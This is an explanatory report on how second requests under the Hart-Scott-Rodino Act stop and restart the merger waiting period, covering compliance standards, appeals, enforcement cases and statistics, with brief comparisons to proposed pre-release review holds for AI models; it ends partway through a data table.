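# Second requests under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act: how a demand for more information stops the merger clock, and whether AI release holds should work the same way

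## Merger notification and the place of the second request in it

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires companies planning a large merger in the US to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division (DOJ), then wait before closing. This waiting period lasts 30 days for most deals. In most cases neither agency opens an investigation and the deal goes ahead. But if the agency that has taken the deal (the reviewing agency) needs to know more, it can send each company a second request, a formal demand for additional information and documents. The companies then cannot close until they have substantially complied and a further waiting period has ended.

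Any review with a deadline raises the question of whether the clock should stop when the reviewer needs more information. If the clock keeps running, a company can gain by answering slowly, but stopping it lets the reviewer gain time by asking for more. For mergers, Congress chose to stop the clock, and companies and agencies have worked under that rule since the late 1970s.

The same problem could arise with advanced AI models. A release hold is a period before an AI model's release during which a government body may examine it. A testing body is a government organisation that evaluates AI models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Suppose a developer submits a model, a fixed-length hold begins, and the testing body asks partway through for more evaluation data, meaning test results, logs, model access and related records that show what the model can do and how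 it behaves. The hold could either keep running or pause until the developer delivers the data. Second requests have paused the merger waiting period in this way for decades.

### Why companies have to wait

US law has long prohibited mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Before 1976, however, companies could complete a merger without telling the government, and by the time the government won in court, the two businesses were often too entangled to separate. Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, recalled that Congress had in mind El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of a potential competitor, which took the government 17 years to undo. The FTC had set up its own notification programme in 1969, but it could not make companies wait, so they could complete a merger while its staff were still gathering facts.

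The waiting period gives the agencies time to act, but neither can block a pending deal by itself. Collins (2026) points out in *Merger Antitrust Law*, a set of notes for a Georgetown law course, that this sets them apart from the European Commission. The reviewing agency must persuade a federal district court to issue an injunction. The companies may close if the waiting period ends and they are under no court order and have not promised to hold off. The FTC used to ask a federal court for a temporary block and then try the case before its own administrative court. In 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that it would challenge mergers only in federal court, according to Fortes (2026) in *Slaughter ruling, Ferguson move narrow US FTC, DOJ merger differences*. ION Analytics reports an early win for the new approach on 14 August, when a New York federal judge blocked the merger of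 Henkel and A-Paint.

In a recent case, the FTC and several states sued on 2 December 2026 to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, two months after both companies had certified substantial compliance with their second requests (Robinson 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). An agency that lets a deal through has not approved it and can still sue after the closing, though it rarely does.

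### Who files and what they hand over

Whether a deal needs a filing depends mostly on its size. In 2026 the first threshold is $133.9 million, measured by the value of the target's voting securities and assets that the buyer would hold after the deal closed. That includes what the buyer already owns, so buying a single share could in principle trigger a filing, as Collins notes. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, sets this threshold at $50 million and a higher one at $200 million, and the FTC adjusts both every year. Above the higher threshold, the size of the companies doesn't matter. Between the two, the companies file only if one has at least $100 million in sales or assets and the other at least $10 million, again before adjustment. Some deals are exempt, such as purchases of goods in the ordinary course of business and of stakes of up to 10% that the buyer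 holds purely as an investment.

FTC analysis suggests that only about 15–20% of US deal activity is reportable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Robinson's total of the FTC's preliminary monthly counts is 2,555 filings for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The final number will probably be a little lower, since the previous year's count fell from 2,101 to 2,006 after the agencies cleaned up their records.

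Buyer and seller each file their own form with both agencies, and the filing carries a fee. Each company supplies data about its businesses and its industry. Collins thinks the most important part is usually the internal business documents submitted under items 4(c) and 4(d) of the form, chiefly analyses of the deal prepared for the company's officers and directors. Each company also swears that it has a signed agreement or letter of intent and intends in good faith to complete the deal, because, according to the FTC guide that Collins reprints, the agencies do not want to spend time on hypothetical mergers. An officer or someone in a similar position must then certify that the contents are true, correct and complete. The agencies keep all of it confidential, including the fact that anyone has filed, unless the matter reaches a court or an administrative proceeding.

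If a filing has gaps, FTC staff may "bounce" it, and the waiting period does not start until the company has fixed them. The statute allows a company that cannot complete the form to submit what it has, with a statement explaining why it left out the rest.

### The longer form of 2025

Much of the recent news about the HSR Act concerns this first filing. In October 2024 the FTC, with the DOJ's agreement, adopted a longer form, which took effect on 10 February 2025. It required companies to describe, among other things, their supply relationships, products still in development and certain earlier acquisitions. The FTC estimated that the longer form would add an average of 68 hours to the 37 hours a filing had previously taken to prepare.

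The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal district court in Texas vacated (cancelled) the rule that created the new form. The judge read the statute as requiring the FTC to show that the benefits reasonably outweighed the costs, and held that the FTC had not shown this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FTC could not name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The court also observed that 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation or further questions, so every filer would be paying for a benefit that could arise in at most 8% of cases.

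On 19 March 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, and the old form came back into use. The agencies still accept the longer form from anyone who prefers it. The appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026 while the agencies consider a replacement. They told the court they aimed to publish any proposal by the end of the year. Collins, writing in August, knew of none.

None of this changed the second request. The lawsuit was about what every filer submits at the outset, whereas a second request comes later and demands far more from a small minority of filers. But when the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on the form, one stated aim was to determine more quickly whether a second request would be necessary. A reviewer can ask everyone for more at the start or ask a few for much more later, and the Texas court faulted the FTC for not properly considering the latter, including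 better-targeted second requests. Anyone designing an AI release hold will face the same choice when deciding what a developer must submit with its model.

### The first waiting period

For most deals, the waiting period starts when both agencies have complete filings from both companies. It lasts 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers (cash bids made directly to a company's shareholders) and certain bankruptcy sales. In a tender offer, the buyer's filing alone starts the period, so that the target of a hostile bid can't block it by never filing. The period ends at 11:59 pm Eastern time on its last day, or on the next business day if the last day falls on a weekend or federal holiday. A buyer that closes the deal or starts running the target's business before then ("gun jumping") risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

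The agencies first decide which of them, if either, will review the deal, a step they call clearance. If only one agency wants the case, that agency takes it. If both want it, their staffs negotiate, and the case normally goes to the agency that knows the industry or one of the companies better. The companies have no formal say. The clock keeps running during clearance, so disputes between the agencies, which Collins says are common in technology, media and health care, reduce the time they have to review the deal.

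The preliminary inquiry comes next. Staff of the reviewing agency call the companies, ask them to provide more material voluntarily, and invite them to explain why the deal poses no antitrust problem. They also interview customers and competitors, usually by telephone. The agencies opened an average of 235 of these inquiries a year between fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2025. The companies can decline to send anything at this stage, but refusing makes a second request more likely, which most companies want to avoid.

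When the FTC (2023) proposed the longer form, it called the review deadlines "extraordinarily short", and its then chair, Lina Khan, wanted Congress to extend them. She argued that Congress had set the 30-day period when filings were far fewer and far simpler. The number of filings gives her argument only limited support. Filings have grown since fiscal 1979, when Baer counts 861, but Baer also counts 3,087 in fiscal 1996, well above recent years, and the agencies managed then with the same 30 days. The complexity of deals may be the better argument, though it is harder to measure. A 2022 bill that Congress did not pass would have lengthened the first period to 120 days for most deals.

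### How the first period ends

The FTC's guide to merger review lists three ways the initial waiting period can end: it can expire, the agencies can end it early, or the reviewing agency can issue a second request.

The waiting period expires automatically, and the agencies send no letter. Once the last day has passed, the companies are free to close the merger, and they have a year to do so before they must file again.

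Early termination is the agencies' decision to end the waiting period before it expires. Either company can request it, and both agencies have to agree. For decades they routinely granted it when neither wanted to investigate. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and have since resumed it, but it remains discretionary, and the FTC warns companies not to plan their deadlines around it.

Sometimes the reviewing agency is nearly satisfied on day 28 and needs another week or two of telephone calls. The companies cannot agree to extend the period, because the FTC's position is that the statute fixes its length. But the buyer can withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which starts a new period of 30 days (or 15) at no extra fee. A buyer can do this only once per deal, and only before a second request arrives. Buyers give the agency this extra time because it may spare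 both companies the second request.

If the agency still has serious concerns, or the deal is too complicated to judge in the time available, it issues a second request. It must do so before the first period expires, and it gets only one per company. Collins thinks this limit explains much of the burden, because an agency with a single chance to ask will ask for everything that could conceivably matter.

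Unlike a subpoena, a second request does not compel the companies to answer, but if they don't, the waiting period will not end and they cannot close the merger. According to Baer, Congress deliberately tied the clock to compliance so that companies eager to close would answer quickly.

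## How a second request stops the clock and what starts it again

The HSR Act (15 U.S.C. § 18a) lets the agencies ask for more information and sets the length of each waiting period. The FTC's rules under the Act specify details such as when a request takes effect and when a response counts as received. These rules appear in *Transmittal Rules* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The Act and the rules differ slightly in places, and in practice the companies follow the rules.

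### Issuing the request

A second request that arrives after the first waiting period has ended has no effect on the clock. According to the FTC, most requests go out before 5 pm on the last day of that period, although the agency has until 11:59 pm.

How staff deliver the request matters because they have so little time. A written request takes effect when the company receives it. Staff can also give notice by email, telephone or in person, as long as they send written confirmation before the waiting period ends. Each company must keep a named contact reachable during business hours throughout that period, and if that person is abroad, it must name a second contact in the US. Staff must also make clear that they are formally requesting additional information. If they only ask a company to clarify an answer on its original form, the clock keeps running.

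The agency can send a second request to any company that had to file, normally both the buyer and the seller. It can also require officers, directors, employees or agents to supply material if it names them in the same request. The FTC and the DOJ can't both send a second request to the same company.

### A new period, not the rest of the old one

The FTC describes a second request as stopping the clock. A full new waiting period begins on the day the companies substantially comply, which is "Day 0 again" on the FTC's timeline. The new period lasts 30 days for most deals and 10 days for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales.

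In an example from the rules, the agency sends requests to both companies on day 26. One company responds on day 35 and the other on day 44. The waiting period ends on day 74, 30 days after the second response. If the old clock had resumed instead, it would have had four days left and the period would have ended on day 48.

The difference is even larger in practice, because the agency usually issues its second request on the last day of the first period. If the clock resumed where it stopped, it would run out within hours of the companies' responses, before anyone could read them. Because the clock restarts, the agency has the full final period to study the responses, however late it asked for them.

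Although a second request in effect starts a new period, the statute treats it as an extension of a single waiting period. The statute lets the agency extend that period by "not more than 30 days" after it receives the responses, but the rules make the extension automatic and fix it at 30 days, or 10 for cash tender offers. A December 2000 law lengthened the extension for most deals from 20 days to 30, one of several changes listed in an FTC notice on govinfo, the government's document site. The extension for cash tender offers stayed at 10 days.

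A very fast response cannot shorten the first period, because the rules use whichever end date is later. This rule can matter only when the final period is shorter than the first. Suppose a buyer making a cash tender offer receives a second request on day 2 and complies on day 3. The ten-day final period would end on day 13, but the buyer would still have to wait until the first period ends on day 15. In an ordinary merger, the 30 days after a response always end later than the first period would have.

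The agency keeps working while the clock is stopped. *Merger Investigations*, a handbook chapter for antitrust lawyers, notes that staff can use the time to get information from third parties and analyse the evidence they already have. By the time the final period starts, staff may be well on the way to a decision.

### Whose response counts

In an ordinary merger, the final period starts only when every company that received a second request has responded. The rules require responses from "all persons" the agency asked, although the statute is less clear because it refers to the date the agency receives the material from "any person" it asked. If the buyer finishes a month before the seller, the period still doesn't start until the seller finishes.

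Each company must send a certification with its response. A response that arrives after 5 pm Eastern time, or on a weekend or holiday, counts as arriving on the next business day. As with the original form, a company may submit a statement explaining any gaps, so an incomplete response can start the clock if it meets the standard of substantial compliance. If a response does not comply with the rules, the agency must promptly tell the company what is wrong, and the response counts as received only when a proper one arrives.

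In a tender offer, by contrast, the buyer's filing alone starts the first waiting period and the buyer's response alone starts the final one, so the target of a hostile bid can't hold up the final period by refusing to answer. The target must still respond within a reasonable time, but *After Responding to the Second Request*, another chapter written for practising lawyers, confirms that its failure to comply doesn't stop the 10-day clock from starting. The statute also bars courts from extending the waiting period on the ground that the target has not complied.

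In bankruptcy sales the rules make the same exception for the seller. There, too, the final period runs from the buyer's response.

The shorter periods apply only to cash tender offers, but the one-sided trigger applies to any tender offer. A buyer that offers its own shares to the target's shareholders therefore faces the ordinary 30-day periods but still doesn't have to wait for the target's response.

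### Limits on the agency and the companies

The agency can send each company only one second request, even if the responses raise new questions. The HSR Act leaves intact the agency's other investigative powers to demand documents and testimony, but using them does not extend the waiting period.

Only a federal district court can extend the final period, and only if the agency applies and the court finds that a company has not substantially complied with the filing requirement or a second request. The court must then extend the period until the company complies, and it may also order the company to comply. An agency that has full responses but still has doubts cannot get an extension just to think longer. It must decide whether to sue before the final period ends, unless the companies agree to wait.

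Companies often agree to wait longer through a timing agreement, which according to the FTC does not alter the statutory period. *Sample Letter Extending Waiting Period*, a model letter for lawyers, could suggest otherwise, because it describes FTC staff asking for a one-week "extension of the thirty-day waiting period" to finish reviewing the companies' material. By the FTC's account, the companies in such a case are promising not to close the deal.

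The rules require the companies to respond within a reasonable time but set no fixed deadline. However, if a company has not certified its response within 18 months of its original filing, the filing lapses, and both companies must file again, pay a new fee and start a new waiting period. A timing agreement cannot extend the 18-month limit.

The limit came from a proposal in the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) to deal with "stale filings", where companies notified a deal, received a second request and never complied. In an example in the eCFR, two companies file on 15 January and receive second requests a month later. They drop the deal after business conditions change, but the buyer does not withdraw its filing, maintaining that it will respond if the deal is ever revived. Under the present rule, its filing lapses on 15 July of the following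 year. Without the rule, the companies could use the old filing to start the final waiting period years later.

A notification can also end much sooner. If a company announces in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that it has ended the merger agreement or tender offer, the rules treat the notification as withdrawn, even if the company says it may try again. The agency therefore doesn't have to keep investigating a deal that the companies have publicly given up.

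### Early termination after a second request

Companies sometimes close a deal without finishing their responses, which they can do if the agencies grant early termination. In the first 30 days, early termination saves a company at most a few weeks of waiting. After a second request, it is worth much more because it can also spare the company the rest of the work of responding.

The FTC explained in 2021 why the agencies need the power to end the waiting period early. Sometimes, before the companies have substantially complied with a second request, staff conclude that the deal is unlikely to harm competition. In other cases the companies negotiate a consent agreement, a settlement that remedies the harm the agency was worried about. Either way, the agency no longer needs the missing documents, but without early termination the companies would still have to finish their response and then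 wait another 30 days before closing.

A second request automatically counts as a refusal of any pending request for early termination. If a company asks again, the agencies normally must have received the responses to the second request before they can agree. As an exception, the rules let the agencies end the waiting period on their own initiative while the second request is still outstanding.

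According to the FTC, the agencies typically grant early termination when an investigation has resolved their concerns, and routinely do so after a consent agreement. They kept it available in both situations during the 2021 suspension. But companies cannot force the agencies to agree that their concerns have been resolved, and without early termination, they must comply with the second request to start the final waiting period.

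### Adding up the time

The length of the whole process is the sum of four parts:

Total time = first period + time to comply + final period + any time the parties agree to add

The first period adds its full 30 or 15 days if the agency issues its request on the last day. If the agency asks earlier, only the days before the request count. In the rules' example, the sum is 26 + 18 + 30 = 74 days. The time to comply runs from the request until both companies have responded in an ordinary merger, or until the buyer has responded in a tender offer. Agreed time includes timing agreements and any extra first period that the buyer creates by withdrawing and refiling. Early termination can shorten the total at any point.

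In a hypothetical ordinary merger, both companies file on Monday 1 June 2026, and the agency sends second requests on Wednesday 1 July, day 30. The buyer complies on 25 August and the seller on 10 September, 71 days after the requests. Thirty days from the seller's response is Saturday 10 October, and the following Monday is Columbus Day, a federal holiday. The waiting period cannot end on a weekend or holiday, so it runs until 11:59 pm on Tuesday 13 October. It ends 134 days after filing, which is 30 + 71 + 30 days, plus 3 for the weekend and holiday.

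If the seller had complied on the same day as the buyer, the period would have ended on 24 September, so the seller's 16-day delay made both companies wait 19 more days. If the agency had sent its requests on day 10 and the companies had taken just as long to respond, they could have closed about three weeks sooner.

Paramount Skydance's hostile bid for Warner Bros. Discovery is an example of a cash tender offer. Paramount filed its notification on 8 December 2025 and received a second request from the DOJ on 23 December, according to MLex's *Paramount Skydance offer for WBD received a second request from US DOJ*. That was day 15, the last day the DOJ could issue one. Paramount (2026) announced that it had certified compliance on 9 February, 48 days later. The final 10 days ran out at 11:59 pm on 19 February, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Says Warner Bros. Discovery Takeover Bid Has Cleared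 a US Antitrust Hurdle*. The wait from filing to expiry was 15 + 48 + 10 = 73 days.

Warner's board opposed the bid throughout this period. It had a signed agreement with Netflix and had rejected Paramount's improved offer on 7 January, according to Paramount's *Schedule TO/A*. The board's opposition didn't affect the clock, because only Paramount's response counted. Under the rule for ordinary mergers, the board could have held up the bid by leaving a second request unanswered, in principle until Warner's own filing lapsed in mid-2027.

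After the period expired, Paramount said there was "no statutory impediment in the U.S." to closing. That was correct under the HSR Act, but Paramount still needed an agreement with Warner's board, shareholder support and clearance from foreign regulators. Bloomberg Law's *Paramount Says Regulatory Waiting Period for Warner Bid Ends* (2026) pointed out that the expiry did not mean the DOJ had approved the deal. The DOJ kept investigating for almost four more months. On 12 June 2026, it announced that it had closed the investigation after concluding that the merger was unlikely to harm competition.

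## What counts as substantial compliance and who decides

The final waiting period starts only when the companies have substantially complied with their second requests, so whoever judges their responses strongly influences when the deal can close. The HSR Act does not define substantial compliance. Neither do the FTC's rules or any court decision, according to *Merger Enforcement* (2006), a staff memo for the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress set up to review the antitrust laws. In practice the reviewing agency decides first, and companies seldom challenge its decision.

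### What Congress expected in 1976

Congress expected second requests to be modest. In the House debate on 2 August 1976, Judiciary Committee chairman Peter Rodino predicted that the House bill would cover only about the 150 largest mergers a year. The agencies could ask for more information during the first 30 days and would then have up to 20 more days to analyse it (Congressional Record, *Antitrust Premerger Notification Act*, 1976).

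In September Rodino told the House that the government would usually ask for "the very data that is already available to the merging parties", which they would already have assembled and analysed. He said long delays and extended searches would be rare. He also explained why Congress had rejected a stronger measure, an automatic stay that would have let the agencies hold up a merger until the end of a full trial. He feared that delays of many months might "kill" most mergers.

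These expectations were more reasonable then than they look now. In the 1970s the agencies relied heavily on structural presumptions, which treated many mergers as presumptively unlawful based on the structure of the market. The agencies now study the likely effects of each deal, which takes far more documents and data. By 2006 the Antitrust Modernization Commission staff had concluded that second requests went far beyond what Congress appeared to have intended.

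The 1976 bill also allowed for incomplete answers. It let the final period start once the agency had received the companies' material and, if they had not fully complied, a certified explanation of why not. The Act as passed works in much the same way. Its wording about substantial compliance is in a separate provision that lets an agency ask a court for more time. Read literally, the Act lets a company start the clock by handing over what it has and explaining the gaps, and the agency must then persuade a court that this was not enough. In practice, however, companies generally treat the clock as stopped until the agency is satisfied.

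### The working standard

Lawyers have had to work out their own standard for substantial compliance. In *Complying with care*, Crauthers, Chhatwal and Quatinetz (2025) describe it as a good-faith effort to provide everything the request covers, with minor omissions excused if they cause no prejudice. They trace this understanding to the legislative history and secondary sources, and note that no court has ruled on its limits.

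Some mistakes are inevitable in a response that can include millions of documents. Crauthers and colleagues mention lost phones, files that nobody collected and errors over legal privilege. They write that staff will generally forgive small lapses if the company's team has been forthright, so candour seems to matter as well as the size of the gap. If a company has dozens of custodians (employees whose files it must search), losing one custodian's phone would probably not prevent substantial compliance as long as the company disclosed it, but leaving out all the email of the executive who sets prices probably would.

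The American Bar Association's *Guidance for Federal Merger Investigations and Complying with "Second Requests"* (2000) expressly takes no view on what counts as substantial compliance, though it advises lawyers on the process from preparing a filing to certifying a response. The association's antitrust section wrote it in consultation with staff from both agencies.

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, later proposed a definition to the Antitrust Modernization Commission. A response would count as substantial compliance unless the agency was "materially impaired in its ability to conduct a preliminary antitrust review". The agency would then have to show why the missing material mattered, and a court would have a test to apply. But agency staff cannot easily say what they would have learned from documents they have never seen.

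A company can also negotiate what it has to supply. The Federal Trade Commission's rules, reprinted in its *Report to Congress* (2001), require every second request to include a notice that the recipient can discuss changes to it. Staff must also offer a meeting, ordinarily within five business days, to explain their concerns about the deal as far as they know them and to discuss the best way to get the relevant material. If a less burdensome request would still meet the investigation's needs, staff must narrow the request or recommend that their superiors do so.

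In 2001, the FTC reviewed its recent second requests and found that staff generally sent a first reply promptly, but that these talks could take considerably longer to produce an agreement. Staff wanted to know how important the material was before agreeing to do without it, and companies were sometimes slow to tell them. In response, the FTC began checking the progress of negotiations about 20 days after each request.

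A change to the second request counts only if it is in writing and signed by the FTC's representative. An earlier edition of *After Responding to the Second Request* warns companies to keep a record of everything they agree on with staff, because an unwritten understanding may leave them vulnerable when they certify compliance. For example, a company that has agreed to search 30 people's files needs proof that staff accepted that number.

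### Certification and the statement of reasons

Each company certifies its own response under 16 CFR 803.6, the rule that also governs the original filing. The person who signs must do so before a notary or under penalty of perjury. According to the FTC guide that Collins reprints, certification of the original filing is meant to preserve the material's value as evidence and make a particular person responsible for its accuracy.

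16 CFR 803.3 requires a company that cannot answer in full to include a statement of reasons for noncompliance. For each incomplete answer, the company must explain why it can't give a full one, what information or documents a full answer would have required, and who, if anyone, has them. If it withholds documents because of legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice among other things, it must give the basis for each claim, usually in a list called a privilege log.

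With the statement, a party can honestly certify a response even though something is missing. Staff can also use it to see where the gaps are, instead of having to find them by working through the documents.

### Acceptance or a deficiency notice

Staff check each response before they accept the certification. According to the earlier edition of *After Responding to the Second Request*, they start with the written answers and data, looking for inconsistencies and skipped questions. They compare the documents with organisation charts, and with the names of people copied in on important papers, to see whether the company has searched the files of everyone likely to have relevant material. They also check that the company has produced email for each agreed custodian and planning documents for every year in the request. Finally, they go through the privilege log for documents the company should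 have handed over.

If staff are satisfied, they tell the companies when the final period will end. If not, they send a deficiency notice listing what is wrong. The company can supply the missing material, negotiate over whether it is necessary, or contest the notice.

A deficiency can delay a merger for longer than it takes to fix. Suppose both companies certify 100 days after filing their deal and expect the final 30-day period to end on day 130. On day 110 staff tell the buyer that its response lacks two years of pricing data, and the buyer provides the data on day 125. Because a response counts as received only once it complies with the rules, the 30 days run from day 125 and end on day 155. The seller has to wait too, even if its own response was complete. A notice on day 129 could have delayed them even longer. The rules require the agency to give notice promptly but set no deadline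 in days.

Staff may also take a more aggressive position on compliance when the timing of a certification puts them under pressure, according to the same edition. For instance, they may question more of the entries in the privilege log. The later edition similarly says that time pressure is likely to make staff assess compliance cautiously and list more deficiencies. These are practitioners' observations, and the effect would be hard to measure because a rushed response may also contain more mistakes. But an agency that needs more time has a reason to find a response incomplete. A testing body would have the same reason if the clock on an AI release hold stayed paused until the body accepted the developer's evaluation data.

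### Appeals inside the agency

A company that disagrees with staff can appeal to a senior official in the same agency. Both agencies introduced these appeals in April 2000, and Congress wrote an appeal into the Act that December. Each agency must now designate a senior official to hear them, and that official cannot have direct responsibility for reviewing any recommendation to challenge the deal.

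The company can appeal to this official to reduce the work while it is still responding, on the grounds that the request is "unreasonably cumulative, unduly burdensome, or duplicative". It can also ask the official to settle a dispute over whether it has already substantially complied.

At the FTC, the General Counsel, the agency's chief lawyer, hears the appeal. The company must first make all reasonable efforts to reach agreement with staff, then petition in a letter of no more than 500 words. The General Counsel has two business days to set a date for a conference, which must normally be held within seven business days of the petition. The company and staff may each submit a memo of up to 1,250 words beforehand. A decision follows within three business days of the conference, so the appeal should take at most ten business days.

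That is quick compared with most litigation, but companies have hardly used it. Nobody had appealed under the Federal Trade Commission's new procedure by June 2001, when the agency reported to Congress. One lawyer said they would have used the procedure if it had existed during their client's case. Others thought the General Counsel's role made the process more credible, but several worried that a petition would damage relations with the staff investigating the deal.

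Companies had still made few appeals to either agency by 2006. That could mean staff were reasonable and companies had no need to appeal. But business groups and lawyers told the Antitrust Modernization Commission that the appeals were unsuccessful or even "useless". The American Bar Association doubted that an agency could ever create a credible appeal against its own requests. These critics represented the companies that receive second requests, so they had an interest in a friendlier tribunal. Even so, the FTC had already found in its own interviews that companies were reluctant to appeal.

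The critics wanted federal magistrates, judicial officers who regularly settle disputes over documents in civil lawsuits, to hear the appeals instead. A magistrate would be independent of the agency, and published decisions could gradually establish what a second request may demand. Opponents replied that magistrates might lack antitrust expertise. Deborah Platt Majoras, then chairman of the FTC, also warned that giving courts a larger role could slow investigations and add to the overall burden. Congress had considered using magistrates in 2000 but chose internal appeals.

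### Enforcement in court

The agency can take a compliance dispute to a federal district court under 15 U.S.C. § 18a(g)(2). Besides extending the waiting period, the court can grant other relief, such as an order not to close the deal. The House bill of August 1976 would have allowed courts to extend the period in an ordinary merger but not required them to. The final Act made the extension mandatory, which strengthened the agencies' position.

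The daily civil penalty for gun jumping comes from a separate provision, § 18a(g)(1), which covers any violation of the Act. The 1976 bill set the maximum at $10,000 a day. Deliberate falsification can also lead to criminal charges. In 2011 Nautilus Hyosung Holdings agreed to plead guilty to obstructing justice after it gave the DOJ false documents about a merger, according to a DOJ press release that Collins lists.

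The Act gives companies no procedure for asking a court to confirm that they have complied. A company that is sure it has complied can certify compliance, announce that it will close the merger when the 30 days are up, and leave it to the agency to sue.

In 1988 McCormick, the spice company, declared that it had substantially complied and would close its deal once the waiting period had run. The FTC obtained a temporary restraining order that stopped the closing until the company complied with the second request. The court held that McCormick had not substantially complied but did not explain why, so the ruling gave later companies little guidance. In 2006 this was still the only reported decision on such a dispute, according to the Antitrust Modernization Commission memo.

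The FTC's 2004 dispute with Arch Coal ended sooner. The FTC authorised its staff to seek a restraining order, and the company responded by withdrawing its certification and supplying more information before they could file the complaint. The handbook chapter describes lawsuits under § 18a(g)(2) as rare but powerful. In discussing companies that give inaccurate data or incomplete answers, it also cites FTC complaints against the Hearst Trust in 2001 and Blockbuster in 2005.

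Collins argued at a hearing in 2005 that companies could instead stop before finishing, submit a statement of reasons for what was missing, and arguably start the final waiting period at once. This is close to the literal reading of the Act. Susan Creighton, who then ran the FTC's Bureau of Competition, replied that the agency's rules might not allow it, citing 16 CFR 803.3. That rule covers a company that is "unable" to give a complete response, which does not obviously include a company that could continue but thinks it has done enough. Collins conceded that companies were not trying this approach because they did not want to litigate, so no court has settled the point.

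### The Amedisys penalty

In the most prominent recent dispute, the DOJ accused Amedisys of falsely certifying compliance. The health insurer UnitedHealth had agreed to buy Amedisys, which provides nursing and hospice care at home, for $3.3 billion. Amedisys certified its compliance in December 2023. According to the DOJ's complaint in *United States, et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated, et al.* (2025), its production was incomplete and lacked the required statement of what was missing. The DOJ alleged that Amedisys knew about these problems but tried to correct them only months later, after the department had found them and notified the company.

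The DOJ and four states sued to block the merger in November 2024. Most of the complaint concerned competition, but the DOJ also sought a civil penalty from Amedisys for violating the HSR Act. In an August 2025 settlement, UnitedHealth and Amedisys agreed to sell at least 164 home health and hospice facilities, and Amedisys agreed to pay $1.1 million and train certain employees in antitrust compliance. According to the DOJ's announcement, *Justice Department Requires Broad Divestitures to Resolve Challenge to UnitedHealth's Acquisition*, the penalty was for falsely certifying that Amedisys's responses were "true, correct, and complete".

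The law firm Davis Polk, in *DOJ announces $1.1 million penalty for false second request certification* (2025), called the penalty unusual. It was also below the maximum, and the DOJ said it had considered the company's internal corrective action and willingness to settle, according to MLex's *Amedisys fine was less than maximum for HSR Act violations* (2025). The $1.1 million equals about 21 days of penalties at $53,088 a day, and was roughly 0.03% of the deal price. For most companies, the risk of further delay and of losing the agency's trust is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine of that size.

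The DOJ objected both to the gaps in Amedisys's response and to the company's failure to disclose them. If Amedisys had listed what was missing, the DOJ might have issued only a deficiency notice. Because Amedisys settled, no court had to decide how complete its response should have been.

Later that month Gail Slater, who then led the DOJ's Antitrust Division, announced a "Comply with Care" task force to target "obstruction and gamesmanship" in investigations. Slater's examples included questionable privilege claims, incomplete information in the original HSR form and missing transaction documents. Crauthers and colleagues found no details on the division's website about how the task force would work. They advised companies to expect deficiency notices after certifying and to have people ready to respond.

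### Why so few disputes reach a court

A company that wants to close its deal can usually fix a deficiency faster than it can dispute it. If the agency asks for two more custodians' files, the company might produce them in a couple of weeks. A lawsuit could take longer, and if the company lost, it would still have to produce the files while the court extended the waiting period. Even if the company won, the ruling would establish only that the final waiting period had started, and the agency could still sue to block the merger.

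The company also needs the goodwill of the staff who judge its response, because they negotiate any settlement and recommend whether to challenge the deal. A DOJ official told the Antitrust Modernization Commission in 2005 that only four of the division's last 250 second-request investigations had resulted in litigation. Most companies therefore have good reason to keep negotiations friendly, even when they think staff are asking for too much.

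Many companies agree on timing with the agency in advance. In a timing agreement, they can promise the agency extra time and also set out how they will comply with the second request, with dates for each step, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Such an agreement makes it less likely that a certification will surprise staff. But companies negotiate it knowing that staff will also judge whether their responses are complete.

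If the agency considers a company's response incomplete, it has to identify the deficiencies. If the company stands by its certification, the agency must be prepared to defend its view before a judge. A company can also certify and refuse to grant extra time, which forces staff to prepare for a possible lawsuit before the final waiting period ends. *After Responding to the Second Request* calls this a hardball tactic and warns that staff may stop discussing a solution and start preparing for litigation. The tactic works best when nothing else is holding up the deal. If the companies still need another regulator's approval, they cannot close anyway, and the agency may feel little pressure to hurry.

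## How rarely second requests are issued

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, companies notified the FTC and DOJ of 2,006 deals. The agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 of them and did so in 41, or 2.1%, according to their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. The FTC accounted for 20 and the DOJ for 21. The rate was also 2.1% in fiscal 2023 (37 deals), but 3.0% in fiscal 2024 (59 deals). These figures count deals, and the agencies send about twice as many requests because the buyer and seller normally each receive one.

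The agencies base their percentages on the 1,944 deals rather than all 2,006 because they had no power to issue a request in most of the other 62. In some, only one company had completed its filing, or the companies had withdrawn before the waiting period began. Others turned out not to need a filing, or came under exemptions for banking and other regulated industries. The agencies also count a buyer's repeat filings for shares in the same company as one deal. Dividing by 2,006 would give 2.0%, so the choice makes little difference here. The 1,944 total is better for judging how often the agencies use their power, while 2,006 is better for judging how much work the filing rules create.

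Since only about 15–20% of US deal activity is reportable, second requests reach only 3 or 4 in every 1,000 US deals.

### The rate over time

The table covers the ten years to fiscal 2025, with late-1990s figures from the agencies' *Summary of Transaction by Fiscal Year* (2000) for comparison. A deal is "eligible" if the agencies could have issued a second request.

| Fiscal year | Notified deals | Eligible deals | Deals with a second request | Share of eligible deals |
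|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 3,087 | 2,864 | 99 | 3.5% |
| 1997 | 3,702 | 3,438 | 122 | 3.5% |
| 1998 | 4,728 | 4,575 | 125 | 2.7% |
| 1999 | 4,642 | 4,340 | 113 | 2.6% |
| 2016 | 1,832 | 1,772 | 54 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2,052 | 1,992 | 51 | 2.6% |
| 2018 | 2,111 | 2,028 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 2,089 | 2,030 | 61 | 3.0% |
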